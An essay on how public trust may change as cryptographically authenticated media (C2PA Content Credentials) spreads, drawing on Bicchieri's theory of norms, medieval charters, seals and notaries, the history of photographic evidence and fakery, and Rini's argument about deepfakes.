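# How public trust will change when authenticated media becomes the default

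## What authenticated media is and what counts as a trust norm

Authenticated media are pictures, recordings and documents that carry checkable proof of their origin and of any later changes. The proof is usually a signed record, attached to the file, that lists who or what made it and which edits followed, a history known as provenance. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose signed records are called Content Credentials. Interest in such records has grown because generative AI can now produce convincing pictures, voices and video of events that never happened. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect synthetic media to eclipse the camera-made kind, and attention to move from spotting fakes towards certifying what is real. If they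 are right, people will see proof of origin often enough to start expecting it, and will treat media that lack it differently.

Suppose a photograph from a demonstration shows a police officer striking a man who is already on the ground, and the police deny that this happened. Nadia sees the picture on a newspaper's website, with a small icon in the corner. She clicks the icon and reads which model of camera took the picture, that an editor cropped it and that the newspaper published it. Tom gets the same picture from a cousin through a messaging app that removes such records from every image, so his copy has none. Ruth sees it on a social network labelled "Made with AI", because someone used an AI tool to sharpen the officer's face and the platform's software detected the trace it left.

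All of them see nearly the same image of the same real event. Nadia has a reason to believe it, Tom has no more reason to believe it than he would have had ten years ago, and the notice gives Ruth a reason to doubt it. Ruth's case may be an accident, but Young and colleagues also describe deliberate "reversal" attacks, which make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine.

### Signatures, certificates, watermarks and labels

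Nadia's icon depends on a digital signature, a code that someone makes with a secret key. The signing software first runs the file through a hash function, which reduces it to a short string of digits that changes if even one pixel is altered. The software then combines that string with the secret key to produce the signature. Nadia's software recomputes the string from the file it received and uses a second, public key to test whether the signature matches. A match means that a holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A forger without the key cannot produce a match, and any later edit to the picture makes the check fail.

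A key is only a long number, though, and doesn't contain the name of a person or company. The name comes from a certificate, in which an issuing firm vouches that the key belongs to a given party. Anybody can set up as an issuer and vouch for themselves, so the checking tool also needs a trust list, which sets out whose certificates it will accept. C2PA keeps one for cameras and software that have passed its tests. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, keeps another for verified news publishers, and it admits organisations without judging the quality or truth of what they publish (*Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials*, 2026). Nadia's icon depends on both lists, since one covers the camera and the other the newspaper. People decide which names go on them, and a viewer who distrusts those people has little reason to care about the icon.

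A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, through changes to pixels or sound that software can detect but people are unlikely to notice. It can survive cropping or a screenshot, either of which may remove a file's attached record, and it often carries a reference number that leads to a stored copy of that record. If the newspaper had added a watermark, Tom could in principle have recovered the record that the messaging app removed. Watermarks are less certain than signatures, which either match or fail, because watermark detectors rely on statistics. IPTC warns that they sometimes miss a real watermark and sometimes report one that isn't there.

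An AI label, like the notice above Ruth's copy, is a visible statement that content was made or altered with AI. TikTok, for example, reads the credentials of uploaded files and adds a label if they list AI use. Visible marks are easy to remove and easy to forge. Content with a credential can also be AI-generated. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach Content Credentials to the images their AI systems generate, so a picture can have a valid signature even if what it shows was never photographed.

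Media are signed if they reach the viewer with a valid, visible credential of origin, and unsigned otherwise. Tom's photograph is therefore unsigned for him, even though the newspaper signed it.

### Why authentic does not mean true

Anyone looking at the picture may want to know whether the file has changed since it was signed, whether it came from the source named in its record, and whether what it suggests is true. A signature shows whether the file has changed. Together with a certificate and a trust list, it is also strong evidence of the source, provided that nobody has stolen the key or broken into the camera. None of these shows that what the picture suggests is true, because a staged photograph can be unaltered and correctly attributed.

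Suppose a campaign group hires two actors, dresses one as a police officer, and photographs a staged beating with a camera that signs its pictures. Nobody edits the file, so the signature is valid, and the group adds its real name. Every entry in the record is accurate, but the picture shows an assault that never happened, and a longer cryptographic key would not prevent this. *Content Credentials (Probably) Won’t Save Photojournalism*, an opinion piece on the photography site Fstoppers, complains that prominent photo contests already fall for staged pictures. A cruder method, which needs no actors, is to point the signing camera at a screen showing an AI-made image. The signature is valid because the camera did take that picture.

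C2PA acknowledges in its explainer that provenance alone cannot establish that content is true, accurate or factual. Young and colleagues add that belief in the content depends on how much the viewer trusts the signer. A signature therefore shifts doubt from the picture to the signer. A reader who already trusts a newspaper can extend that trust to its signed pictures wherever they appear. But a reader who thinks the newspaper invents stories will find the signature worthless, or count it against the picture.

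In October 2026 the British government began a trial of credentials on some of its digital output. Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, the page that announces the trial, invites the public, journalists and fact-checkers to confirm that an item came from an official channel. It also expresses the hope that people will trust what they see from government. Credentials can confirm the source, but that alone won't lead a citizen who thinks ministers lie to believe them.

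Some of the confusion comes from the word "authentic." C2PA defines authenticity as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, while in everyday English an authentic photograph is one that shows something real. The actors' photograph therefore meets C2PA's definition even though most people would call it a fraud.

### What a trust norm is

Signatures can work exactly as designed and still change nothing if nobody expects anybody to look at them. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the standard account of such expectations. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, builds the definition of a social norm from these parts:

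- **Empirical expectations:** a person believes that a sufficiently large part of the group follows the rule.
- **Normative expectations:** she believes that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks people ought to follow it, and may punish those who do not.
- **Conditional preference:** she prefers to follow the rule on condition that she holds both of those expectations.

Bicchieri's earlier book, *The Grammar of Society*, adds contingency, which requires people to know that the rule exists and which situations it covers. A convention needs only the empirical expectation. For example, people put the fork on the left because others do. Nobody is tempted to cheat on that rule, whereas norms arise where people are tempted.

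A trust norm is a shared expectation about what people will, and should, accept as proof. Bicchieri ties norms to actions that people control, and nobody can simply decide to believe a photograph. But people do control whether they forward it, cite it in an argument, print it, or let it decide a complaint against an officer, and others can approve or disapprove of these acts. A trust norm for authenticated media might be that people should not treat a recording of a disputed event as settling the matter unless its origin can be checked or somebody can explain why it cannot. People would be tempted to break this norm because they enjoy sharing clips that embarrass their opponents, and checking a clip takes time. Newsrooms that want to sign their pictures also have to pay for certificates and rework their publishing systems. The sanction for breaking the norm could be as mild as a friend asking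 where a clip came from.

Under this definition, a survey that finds most people in favour of credentials is weak evidence of a trust norm, because Bicchieri predicts that people will do what they think their group expects even when their own opinions differ. Better questions would ask whether respondents think others check, and whether anyone would think less of them for not checking. In Bicchieri's model any norm has two stable states, one in which everybody follows it and one in which nobody does, and expectations hold each state in place. A trust norm could therefore fail to appear for years and then spread quickly, much as happened with attitudes to smoking.

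### When a missing credential needs explaining

Authentication is the default expectation once people want an explanation for a missing credential. That fits Bicchieri's picture of norms as default rules, which people follow without thinking and notice mainly when something violates them. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*, from a group that promotes the technology, compares a picture without credentials to a cereal box without nutrition information. The comparison is useful because defaults apply to particular categories. A shopper who would wonder what went wrong with a blank cereal box buys loose apples without a thought. Similarly, people might come to demand credentials on ministers' statements and news agency photographs long before they notice their absence on a cousin's holiday photos.

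Within a category, most genuine items would have to arrive signed, viewers would have to see the credential without looking for it, and innocent reasons for its absence would have to be rare. None of these conditions is met yet. IPTC reports that, as of July 2026, users do not see credentials by default. Some need a browser plug-in, and LinkedIn displays the icon but strips the record from the image it shows. While platforms behave like this, a missing credential is mostly a sign of which app a picture has passed through.

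The bodies that promote credentials disagree about whether people should draw conclusions when a credential is missing. IPTC anticipates that audiences will come to expect provenance and may treat content without it with suspicion, and it hopes that a missing credential will one day be a sufficient signal. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without credentials is "Maybe". It says it does not intend to create a two-tier system and warns against judging a file purely by whether it has a credential. Young and colleagues want research on how to stop viewers discrediting legitimate media that lack one. C2PA's advice is sound for now, but it will be hard to keep following. If a credential is a reason to believe a picture more, its absence must be at least a slight reason to believe it less. The strength of that reason depends mainly on coverage, the share of genuine media that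 is still signed when it reaches viewers.

### Restored belief, division, or little change

The public question is what happens to shared belief, meaning agreement across social and political groups that a recorded event took place. A police union and demonstrators share a belief if both accept that an officer struck a man, even if they disagree about whether the officer was right to do so. Proof of origin could restore such agreement, divide society by access to verification, or change little. Access means being able both to sign one's own recordings and to check other people's. The table lists what an observer in 2035 should find in each case, including a row on the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by calling a genuine recording fake.

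| What to look at | Shared belief is restored | Society divides by access to verification | Little changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed recording that embarrasses one side | Both sides accept that the event took place | Acceptance depends on who can check it, and on whose trust list they use | Each side accepts or rejects it much as before |
| Genuine footage from a witness with no signing device | It still gets a hearing through other evidence | Many people dismiss it for lack of a credential | People judge it by who sent it, as they do today |
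| The liar's dividend | It shrinks, because denial of a signed recording is costly | It shrinks against large publishers and grows against ordinary witnesses | It stays about the same |
| Habits of checking | People check, and expect others to | Newsrooms, courts and the well equipped check; others cannot or do not | Few people look, even where credentials are present |

Security agencies in the United States and allied countries have made a hopeful case for authenticated media. The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2025 guidance, *Content Credentials*, treats loss of trust online as a danger to whole communities and presents verifiable media as critical to transparency. This argument is strongest where people doubt the file and much weaker where they doubt the signer. A society that cannot agree on which newspapers to believe may gain very little from knowing which one published a picture.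 Uneven access to authentication could also be enough to divide people, even if neither C2PA nor anyone else intends it.

The gap in trust between groups is a better guide to which outcome has arrived than the national average. If trust in recordings rises among people with the newest phones and falls by as much among everybody else, the average will not move, hiding both changes. The outcomes can also coexist, with one in courts and another on social media.

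### Forecasting from past cases

One way to put odds on these outcomes is to ask how similar cases turned out. In reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg (2006) describes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the forecaster chooses a class of comparable past cases, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new case within that distribution. Flyvbjerg calls this the outside view. Forecasts based on the details of the case at hand, the inside view, tend towards optimism.

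Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would finish in 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said about 40 percent had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He had known this all along but had not used it. The team went ahead and took eight years, and its curriculum went largely unused.

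The method has a fair record in costing large projects, the field that uses it most. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found a generally positive response, with exceptions such as a study of a large Danish public project where the method did not improve the estimates. They also discuss its main weakness, the choice of cases. A broad class groups cases that differ in important ways, while a narrow one contains too few. Forecasters may also pick cases that support the answer they want. Something new may have no true precedents. Nobody had built a fusion power plant, so one group that wanted to estimate the cost of such plants had to use projects of similar novelty and complexity from other fields.

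Missing data is only part of the difficulty. In the philosophy paper *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek points out that an event's probability can change with the way one classifies it, and argues that every major interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem. Content Credentials, for example, fit equally well with proofs of origin that powerful institutions adopted, such as the seal and the website certificate, and with notices that work only if ordinary people stop to read them, such as nutrition labels and privacy policies. A forecaster who starts from seals will probably predict slow but wide acceptance, while one who starts from privacy policies will predict that almost nobody will look at the credentials.

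Cantarelli and colleagues report one safeguard, which is to gather a large pool of cases before selecting from it by stated criteria. For proofs of origin, the pool should include schemes that failed, though these are harder to find because a seal that nobody trusted leaves fewer archival records than one that everybody trusted. Running the forecast with more than one reference class would also show whether the result depends on the choice of class. Whatever the selection rule, a method built on precedent can miss an unprecedented outcome, as Flyvbjerg admits. Earlier forms of proof may never have been used in conditions where almost any recording could be forged cheaply and convincingly.

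## Charters, seals and notaries, 1100 to 1700

In twelfth-century England, a monastery with a good scribe could forge a royal charter, the document by which a king granted land or privileges, and hardly anyone could have proved it false. Yet within two hundred years, English courts preferred such documents to the sworn memory of neighbours. Forgery was still common when people came to accept written proof, so reliable detection can't be the reason they accepted it.

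### Sheepskins against sworn memory

In 1102 the clergy at Canterbury quarrelled over whether the pope's letters outweighed the spoken word of three bishops. One party called the letters "sheepskins blackened with ink". *Tenacious Letters*, by the historian Michael Clanchy, uses the quarrel to show how people then ranked evidence. A man's own word before reliable witnesses came first, then the word of a messenger carrying his master's ring or knife, and writing came third.

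People had good reason at the time to trust a witnessed ceremony over a charter. Few could read Latin, but anyone could watch a donor hand over a knife or a piece of turf, and a court could later question the witnesses. Early charters often lacked a date, a place of issue or the scribe's name because their makers considered them an afterthought to the ceremony. Durham Cathedral still has the broken knife with which Stephen de Bulmer made a gift in the middle of the twelfth century. The monks kept it even though the parchment label on its handle recorded the details of the gift.

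Clanchy's *From Memory to Written Record, England 1066-1307* is the standard account of the shift to written records. About 2,000 charters and writs (short royal orders) survive from Anglo-Saxon England, and tens of thousands survive from the thirteenth century alone. Clanchy estimates that scribes may have written eight million charters in that century just for smallholders and serfs. People came to trust documents slowly, as they handled them and learned what a document could and could not do.

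### How much was forged

Clanchy also classified 164 charters that bear the name of Edward the Confessor, king from 1042 to 1066, counting 44 as forged, 64 as genuine and 56 as uncertain. Lin Zhiqiang (2022), in *Charter Forgeries in Medieval England and Royalty's Response*, points out that Clanchy worked from a catalogue published in 1968, and that scholars have since settled many of the doubtful cases, mostly as forgeries. Lin counts at least 64 forged, or 39 percent. Both figures cover only surviving charters, mostly from the archives of monasteries that had reasons to forge, so they cannot show what share of all charters was false. Many of the forgeries come from Westminster Abbey. Mason (1988), in *Post-conquest forgeries of charters*, lists 33 of Edward's charters among the abbey's altered or invented texts.

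Historians disagree about how the monks saw their forgeries. Clanchy argues that many were bringing old claims up to date. Norman kings and their judges wanted specific documents, and an abbey whose claim to a village had rested for generations on a ceremony wrote the charter it felt it should have had. Lin finds this too generous and points to Canterbury, whose archbishop used forged charters to win seniority over York. *The evolution of forgery in the twelfth century*, an essay on priories in southern England, adds cases that fit Clanchy's account badly, since newly founded houses also forged documents, sometimes about events only a few years old.

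One of these was Breamore Priory in Hampshire, founded in the 1130s. Its canons forged a charter of Henry I listing property, most of which they were disputing with their neighbours, and apparently offered it as a model when they asked Henry II for a charter. His clerks dropped some phrases that no royal scribe would have used and kept much of the rest. The resulting charter was genuine but recorded a partly invented grant, much as the signed photograph was authentic but showed a staged beating.

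Kings had no good way to tell a genuine charter from a forged one. In 1187 Henry II heard a dispute between Bury St Edmunds and Canterbury over which had the right to try a killing on a Suffolk manor. Each side produced a charter of Edward the Confessor, and the charters contradicted each other. The king admitted that both looked equally old, told the parties to let whoever could take the right take it, and walked out.

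### Seals, witnesses and copies

The usual safeguards linked the parchment to something outside it. A seal was a lump of wax stamped with an engraved die (the matrix) that belonged to the grantor. Even people who could not read could recognise its picture, such as the king on horseback, and Clanchy thinks seals caught on partly because they resembled the knives and rings that people already trusted. A witness list named people whom a court could summon while they were alive. Some donors used several safeguards at once. For example, a charter for Sele Priory in Sussex had a seal, two handwritten crosses and a list of witnesses, and the donor also laid a Gospel book on the altar.

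A seal showed only that somebody had pressed the right matrix into the wax, and that person need not have been the owner. Hoskin and New, in *‘By the Impression of My Seal’. Medieval Identity and Bureaucracy*, worked with a forensic expert who compared the handprints in the wax of medieval deeds from Hereford. Five deeds from the second quarter of the thirteenth century, each in the name of a different donor, have the same person's print on the back of every seal. Forgers could also take a genuine seal from one document and attach it to another.

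Registers were harder to cheat because a forger also had to get a false entry into a book that someone else kept. From the early thirteenth century the Chancery, the royal writing office, kept copies of the documents it issued. But a register protects honest people only if clerks can find the entries. In 1272 Henry III told the pope that some royal letters shown by the prior of Christ Church, Canterbury, must be forgeries, because a very careful search had found no copies. Historians have since found the copies on the roll for 1265.

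A register could also preserve forged material. Coventry's monks won Henry I's approval for forged charters around 1110, later doubled the forged content, and obtained confirmations from Stephen and Henry II. In the thirteenth century, Henry III's clerks copied the forged material into the official rolls.

### What a notary added

Clanchy remarks that notaries would have been a more sensible way to authenticate documents than seals, and southern Europe relied on them. Suppose a widow in thirteenth-century Bologna sells a house. She and the buyer go to a notary, who has trained, passed an examination and been licensed by a public authority. He hears them both state the terms in front of witnesses and writes a short note in his register with the date, the place and everyone's names. From that note he draws up the full deed, using standard wording from a manual, and ends it with his name and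 his own hand-drawn emblem. If the buyer loses the deed, the notary, or whoever takes over his register, can write another. If the widow's son later denies the sale, the court presumes the deed is genuine unless he can prove it false.

That presumption put the burden of proof on whoever challenged the deed. An Englishman could deny that he had made a sealed deed, and a jury would then decide. An Italian who challenged a notary's deed had to overcome the word of an official who had watched the transaction and kept his own record of it. The presumption covered only what the notary saw and did, so if the widow lied about owning the house, a genuine deed would record her false claim.

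Civil-law countries, whose legal systems descend from Roman law, kept the arrangement. A French royal ordinance of 1539 required notaries to keep registers. In France, anyone who wants to dispute a notary's record of what the notary personally witnessed must still bring a special forgery proceeding.

The American notary has little in common with the civil-law notary except the name. State governments appoint millions of notaries, most without legal training, to check a signer's identity and watch the signature or administer an oath. They do not draft the document or review its terms, and many states do not require them to keep a journal. Their certificate is useful evidence that the named person signed, but of little else. Swindlers in the United States exploit the shared name by advertising as *notarios* to Latin American immigrants, who expect a trained lawyer.

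### How scholars learned to catch forgeries

For most of this period, people who doubted a document had few ways to check it. King John doubted a charter from Bury St Edmunds but could find no fault in it, so he could only ask why the monks had never produced it before.

In 1440 Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, showed that a document's wording could reveal that it was forged. The Donation of Constantine, forged in the eighth or ninth century, purported to be a fourth-century grant in which the emperor Constantine gave the pope power over the western empire. Valla, whose patron was fighting the pope over Naples, argued that nobody at Constantine's court could have written it. The text lists satraps, a Persian title, among Rome's dignitaries, and it treats Constantinople as an established seat of the Church before the city existed under that name. Valla also asked why no historian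 of the time had mentioned such a large gift. Defenders continued to argue that the document was genuine until around 1600, when Cardinal Baronius, the Catholic Church's leading historian, conceded that it was false.

Valla had attacked a single document, but Jean Mabillon, a French Benedictine monk, developed a general method for judging charters after a Jesuit scholar, Daniel Papebroch, cast doubt on the oldest ones in Benedictine archives. Mabillon's *De re diplomatica* (1681) describes what was normal in each period for writing material, handwriting, Latin style, formulas, dating, signatures and seals, with engraved samples for readers to compare. His main rule was to consider all these features together, since an honest scribe might make a mistake and a forger might get one feature right. Papebroch accepted the answer. The method depended on having many charters that scholars already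 trusted, so it could hardly have been developed at the start of the period.

### Honest people without documents

Long before Mabillon, people could lose a claim because they had no charter. The Statute of Gloucester (1278) summoned everyone who claimed a franchise, meaning a privilege such as holding a court, to appear before the king or his judges. In the *quo warranto* ("by what warrant") cases that followed, Edward I's lawyers often argued that only a specific written grant would do. But earlier kings had made many grants without charters, so a family could have a true claim and no document to prove it. In one chronicler's story, Earl Warenne held up the rusty sword his ancestor had carried at the Conquest. The abbot of Chertsey produced a forged charter and succeeded. A rule against false claims thus favoured a forger over honest holders without papers, who were in much the same position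 as Tom with his stripped photograph.

The rule threatened nearly all the great landowners, who had the political weight to resist it. In the 1290s the government suspended the cases and accepted possession "from time out of mind" as a legitimate claim. A statute of 1290 set the cutoff at 1189, so people who could show possession since before then needed no charter.

Ordinary people with spoken agreements had less leverage. From the thirteenth century the common-law courts expected a plaintiff to offer written evidence of an agreement, and dismissed a claim that rested on his word alone. Chest of Books' *Covenant The Contract Under Seal* traces how a sealed charter, once one way of proving a debt, became a form of contract with its own legal action. Judges later created another way to sue on spoken promises, and by the early seventeenth century such suits were easy to bring. It was also easy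 to find witnesses who would swear to a promise nobody had made, and the law did not let the parties testify.

Parliament responded in 1677 with the Statute of Frauds. It barred lawsuits over certain agreements unless the person being sued, or an agent, had signed a written note of the terms. The agreements included sales of land, guarantees of another person's debt, agreements made in consideration of marriage and agreements that would take more than a year to perform. Sales of goods for £10 or more also required a written note, unless the buyer had paid something or taken some of the goods.

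Under the Statute of Frauds of 1677, if a farmer shook hands on the sale of a field and then got a better offer, the buyer could not enforce the agreement in court without signed writing, even if he had a dozen honest witnesses. The agreement itself was still valid. Within a decade, judges in the Court of Chancery were making exceptions for buyers who had already taken possession, because sellers could otherwise use a law against fraud to commit fraud. This helped only buyers who had visibly acted on the bargain and could pay for a Chancery suit. Parliament eventually agreed with the statute's critics and repealed most of its contract rules in 1954, though in England a guarantee still needs written evidence.

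### Who could afford proof

Seals spread down the social scale. The king is the only person in Edward the Confessor's England who is known to have had a seal for documents. About a century later, according to Chest of Books' *History Of The Seal*, a litigant attacked an old charter because it had no seal. Richard de Luci, Henry II's chief minister, replied that seals suited only kings and great men, and that in the past not every petty knight had one. By the fourteenth century men and women across society owned seal matrices, some bought ready-made, according to the Imprint Project, a study of the prints on medieval seals.

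Clanchy also reports that a statute of Edward I's reign required even serfs to have seals. This is usually taken to mean the Statute of Exeter of 1285, which seems to have covered villagers called to give sworn evidence at official inquiries. The statute is good evidence that lawmakers thought a serf could get a seal, but weaker evidence that most serfs had one. A seal also did not guarantee a serf a hearing, because the royal courts would not protect his land against his own lord, whatever charters he held.

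The strongest proof stayed expensive. Bury St Edmunds paid 1,000 marks (about £667) in 1189 for Richard I to confirm a single privilege, and had to pay again in 1198. Notaries were easier to reach, at least in the Italian cities. The chronicler Giovanni Villani counted about 600 in Florence in the 1330s, when the city had perhaps 100,000 people.

### Why written proof held

English courts took nearly two centuries to move from the sheepskins of 1102 to Edward I's demand for charters, and almost four more to reach the signed contracts of 1677. Progress was uneven, and Lin cites an argument that the many forgeries after the Conquest lowered trust in written evidence and pushed litigants back towards spoken testimony and trial by ordeal.

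The change continued mainly because courts could reject a claim with no document behind it, which gave people a reason to get one whatever they thought of parchment. Cheap seals made that demand bearable, and officials kept copies that judges could check against. The exceptions also mattered, because the great landowners would have had every reason to fight written proof itself if Edward I's lawyers had won outright. Expert detection of forgeries mattered less than one might suppose, since the courts had settled on documents about four hundred years before Mabillon.

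Officials' power to reject people who lack the right document will be the hardest of these features to reproduce for pictures and recordings. A landowner without a charter could lose a privilege, but someone who shares a photograph loses nothing by ignoring its credential. If the medieval pattern holds, people will first come to expect credentials where an official can reject media without them, as in a courtroom or an insurance claim.

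## Photographs as evidence, from 1839 to deepfakes

English courts pushed people towards written proof by turning away those who came without it, but people came to trust photographs without such pressure. Soon after the French government published Louis Daguerre's process in 1839, people treated photographs as proof that could not be false, although photographers had begun faking them almost at once. In 1840 Hippolyte Bayard, a rival inventor who lived until 1887, photographed himself slumped and half-naked as a corpse. He felt that the government had passed him over, and he wrote on the back that officials had been generous to Daguerre but had done nothing for Mr Bayard, who had therefore drowned himself.

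Most early alterations had mundane motives, according to *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023), which draws on the work of the curator Mia Fineman. An exposure that suited the land left the sky blank, so photographers printed the land from one negative and the clouds from another, often using the same clouds in several pictures. Portrait studios hired artists to make sitters look better in their pictures. Retouched photographs hung in exhibitions by the 1850s, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out.

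Others faked photographs for political reasons. The Paris Commune, a revolutionary government, held the city for two months in 1871 before the French army crushed it. Later that year, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert sold fake pictures of the Commune's crimes. He had photographed the empty streets, posed actors as killers and victims, and pasted the heads of real Communards onto the actors' bodies. Each print had a date and a list of the people in it. In the 1930s, a historian still believed they were unaltered photographs of staged events.

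### Mumler's ghosts

The first major public dispute over faked photographs was about portraits that appeared to show ghosts. In 1861 William Mumler, an amateur photographer in Boston, developed a self-portrait and found a hazy young woman beside him. He later said she was a cousin who had died twelve years before. The Civil War had just begun, and soon many bereaved families were willing to pay for a portrait with a ghost in it. In *That's The Spirit*, a BackStory radio interview, the historian Peter Manseau explains that Mumler never guaranteed a ghost, so a disappointed customer might come back and pay again.

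Then Bostonians began to recognise the ghosts in Mumler's photographs as living neighbours. One former client found his living wife shown as a spirit in someone else's picture, according to National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'*. Mumler moved to New York, where the mayor's marshal visited his studio under a false name, sat for a portrait and arrested him for fraud.

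Mumler's preliminary hearing in 1869 lasted seven days. The American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery* describes photographers explaining how darkroom tricks could produce spirit photographs like his, and the showman P. T. Barnum testifying that he had bought Mumler's pictures to exhibit as humbug. Mumler's lawyers replied that people had also scoffed at the telegraph. Each expert admitted that he had not seen Mumler use any of the tricks. The magistrate said that whatever he might believe about trickery, the prosecution had not proved it, and he dropped the charges. Mumler went back to making spirit photographs, but he had spent $3,000 on his defence and lost much of his reputation.

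Nobody at the hearing could show how Mumler had made the pictures. But in 1875, Paris police raided the studio of another spirit photographer, Édouard Buguet, and found plates with ghostly figures already exposed on them. He confessed and went to prison. Even then, some of his customers told the court that they had recognised their dead relatives, and they refused to change their minds. Evidence about how a picture was made may do little to persuade people who have their own reasons to believe in it.

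The New York *World*, the newspaper that had pressed the case against Mumler, asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" It predicted ruined reputations and baffled historians. Yet within twenty years, American lawyers were routinely bringing photographs to court.

### A witness for every picture

In 1859 the United States Supreme Court compared photographic copies of seals and signatures and concluded that a supposed Mexican grant of land in California was a forgery. By the 1880s photographs often appeared in American trials, according to *Photographic Evidence* by the legal historian Jennifer Mnookin.

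Some judges were enthusiastic about photographic evidence. In an 1882 murder case in Georgia, according to the magazine *Cabinet*, the victim had already been buried, so the jury could not inspect the cut in his throat. The trial court let the jury see a photograph of it. The chief justice approved, and Mnookin, in *Photographs furnish evidence*, quotes him calling the sun an "impartial and truthful witness" that would be more accurate than human memory.

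The rule that courts settled on was much more cautious than the chief justice's language. In her 1998 article *The Image of Truth*, Mnookin argues that judges compared photographs to the maps and diagrams a witness might use to illustrate her testimony. Someone therefore had to swear that the picture was a fair likeness, but that person did not have to be the photographer. If a bridge had collapsed, a woman who crossed it every day could vouch for a photograph of it even if she knew nothing about cameras. Legally, her testimony was the evidence, and the photograph only helped the jury follow it. According to Mnookin, however, jurors took photographs as proof in their own right, and lawyers offered them for that reason.

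Automatic cameras made the legal theory hard to maintain. In 1961 the supreme court of Washington State considered a store camera that photographed each cheque together with the person cashing it. The clerk could not remember the customer, but she recognised her initials on the cheque and the shop interior behind him, and the court accepted this as enough. A federal appeals court went further in 1976. Bank robbers had locked the staff in the vault before the camera started, so no witness could say that the film matched what had happened. The prosecution called people who described how the bank had installed the camera, what set it off, who removed the film and how it was developed, and the court accepted the pictures as evidence.

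Lawyers call this the "silent witness" rule. A picture can itself be evidence of what it shows, provided that somebody proves it came from a reliable process. The Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, allow for this by accepting proof that a process or system produces accurate results. A person still has to testify, but about the machine and the handling of the film. A Content Credential is an attempt to record the same sort of information automatically. (How courts are adapting to AI-made evidence belongs with the current law on credentials.)

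The rule worked well in 1976 partly because faking film of a bank robbery overnight would have been extremely difficult. Nobody in that courtroom had to consider the possibility seriously, so the judges only had to ask whether the camera worked and whether anyone had tampered with the film.

### How faking became shameful

Newspapers had no rule requiring a witness to vouch for a photograph. For decades their engravers had redrawn and embellished photographs by hand, and when printers learned to reproduce photographs directly, they kept touching them up. Film-makers covered the Spanish-American War of 1898 with staged cavalry charges and toy boats. That year the editor of a photography magazine remarked that "everybody 'fakes'", and as late as 1902 a photographer defended faking to a professional association as a route to a higher, spiritual truth.

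Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, traces the change to writers. In the 1880s, reporters openly invented details to add colour. By the late 1890s they had begun to think of themselves as professionals who dealt in facts, and "fake" had turned from trade slang into an insult. News photographers then took up the word, calling their less scrupulous rivals fakers while promising accuracy themselves and pointing to the camera's mechanical nature.

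This took time and did not reach everyone. In the 1920s the New York *Evening Graphic* was still printing "composographs", staged scenes with celebrities' faces pasted in. In the Soviet Union, Stalin's retouchers removed three colleagues from a 1926 photograph over successive versions until he was alone. Soviet and American editors had much the same cameras and airbrushes, but an American news photographer risked disgrace for altering a picture that way, while a Soviet retoucher risked far worse for refusing to.

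Digital editing revived the fear of 1869 that photographs could no longer serve as evidence. In 1982 *National Geographic* digitally moved two Egyptian pyramids closer together for its cover. Three years later the *Whole Earth Review* put a doctored flying saucer on its own cover and announced the end of photography as evidence of anything. Photoshop went on sale in 1990 and made such editing cheap. But newspapers kept printing photographs, and readers mostly kept believing them. The philosopher Dominic Lopes, whom Habgood-Coote quotes, thinks this is because newsrooms and forensic laboratories treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish people for it. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* sacked Brian Walski, a photographer in Iraq, for merging two pictures of a British soldier and a crowd into a more dramatic one.

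That explanation applies to people who could lose their jobs, but not to Tom's cousin, who has no editor and forwards a picture through a messaging app.

### Rini's argument that recordings keep people honest

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argued that AI-generated video would do what Photoshop had not. A deepfake is a recording that machine learning has fabricated or altered, usually to show a real person doing or saying something they never did. Rini was less worried that people would believe deepfakes than that they would stop believing everything else. The argument runs:

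1. People know most public facts from testimony, meaning what others tell them. Relying on it is reasonable partly because those who lie or talk nonsense lose their reputations.
2. Recordings strengthen this discipline. They expose false statements afterwards, and the thought that a camera may be running makes people more careful beforehand.
3. Recordings can do this because they give viewers something close to a direct look at the event. A painting depends on the painter's honesty, and a recording does not depend on anyone's in that way.
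4. Once everybody knows that convincing fakes exist, people can plausibly dispute any recording, and each public dispute teaches viewers to treat recordings as just somebody's word.
5. Somebody's word cannot be an independent check on somebody else's.

Lying then becomes safer, and over time people have less reason to trust what strangers tell them. Rini calls the current role of recordings an "epistemic backstop".

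Good cases support the second premise. President Nixon and his aides denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up. Then a tape from June 1972 emerged on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. Defenders who had vouched for him turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign dismissed a reporter's complaint that its manager had grabbed her, saying that none of more than 100 journalists had caught it on camera. Journalists then found two videos of it from different angles. The claim that recordings deter lies is harder to support. Rini suspects that false testimony has declined a lot since recording became widespread, but offers no measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one.

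For most of a century, courts denied something like the third premise by treating every photograph as part of a witness's testimony. Rini's own history includes another awkward case. In 1920 Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, published photographs of fairies taken by two girls in Yorkshire. Technicians at Kodak found no sign of faking but refused to certify the pictures, so Doyle relied on the "frank nature" of one of the girls, much as the medieval clergy had considered the character of witnesses. Sixty years later the women admitted that the fairies were cardboard.

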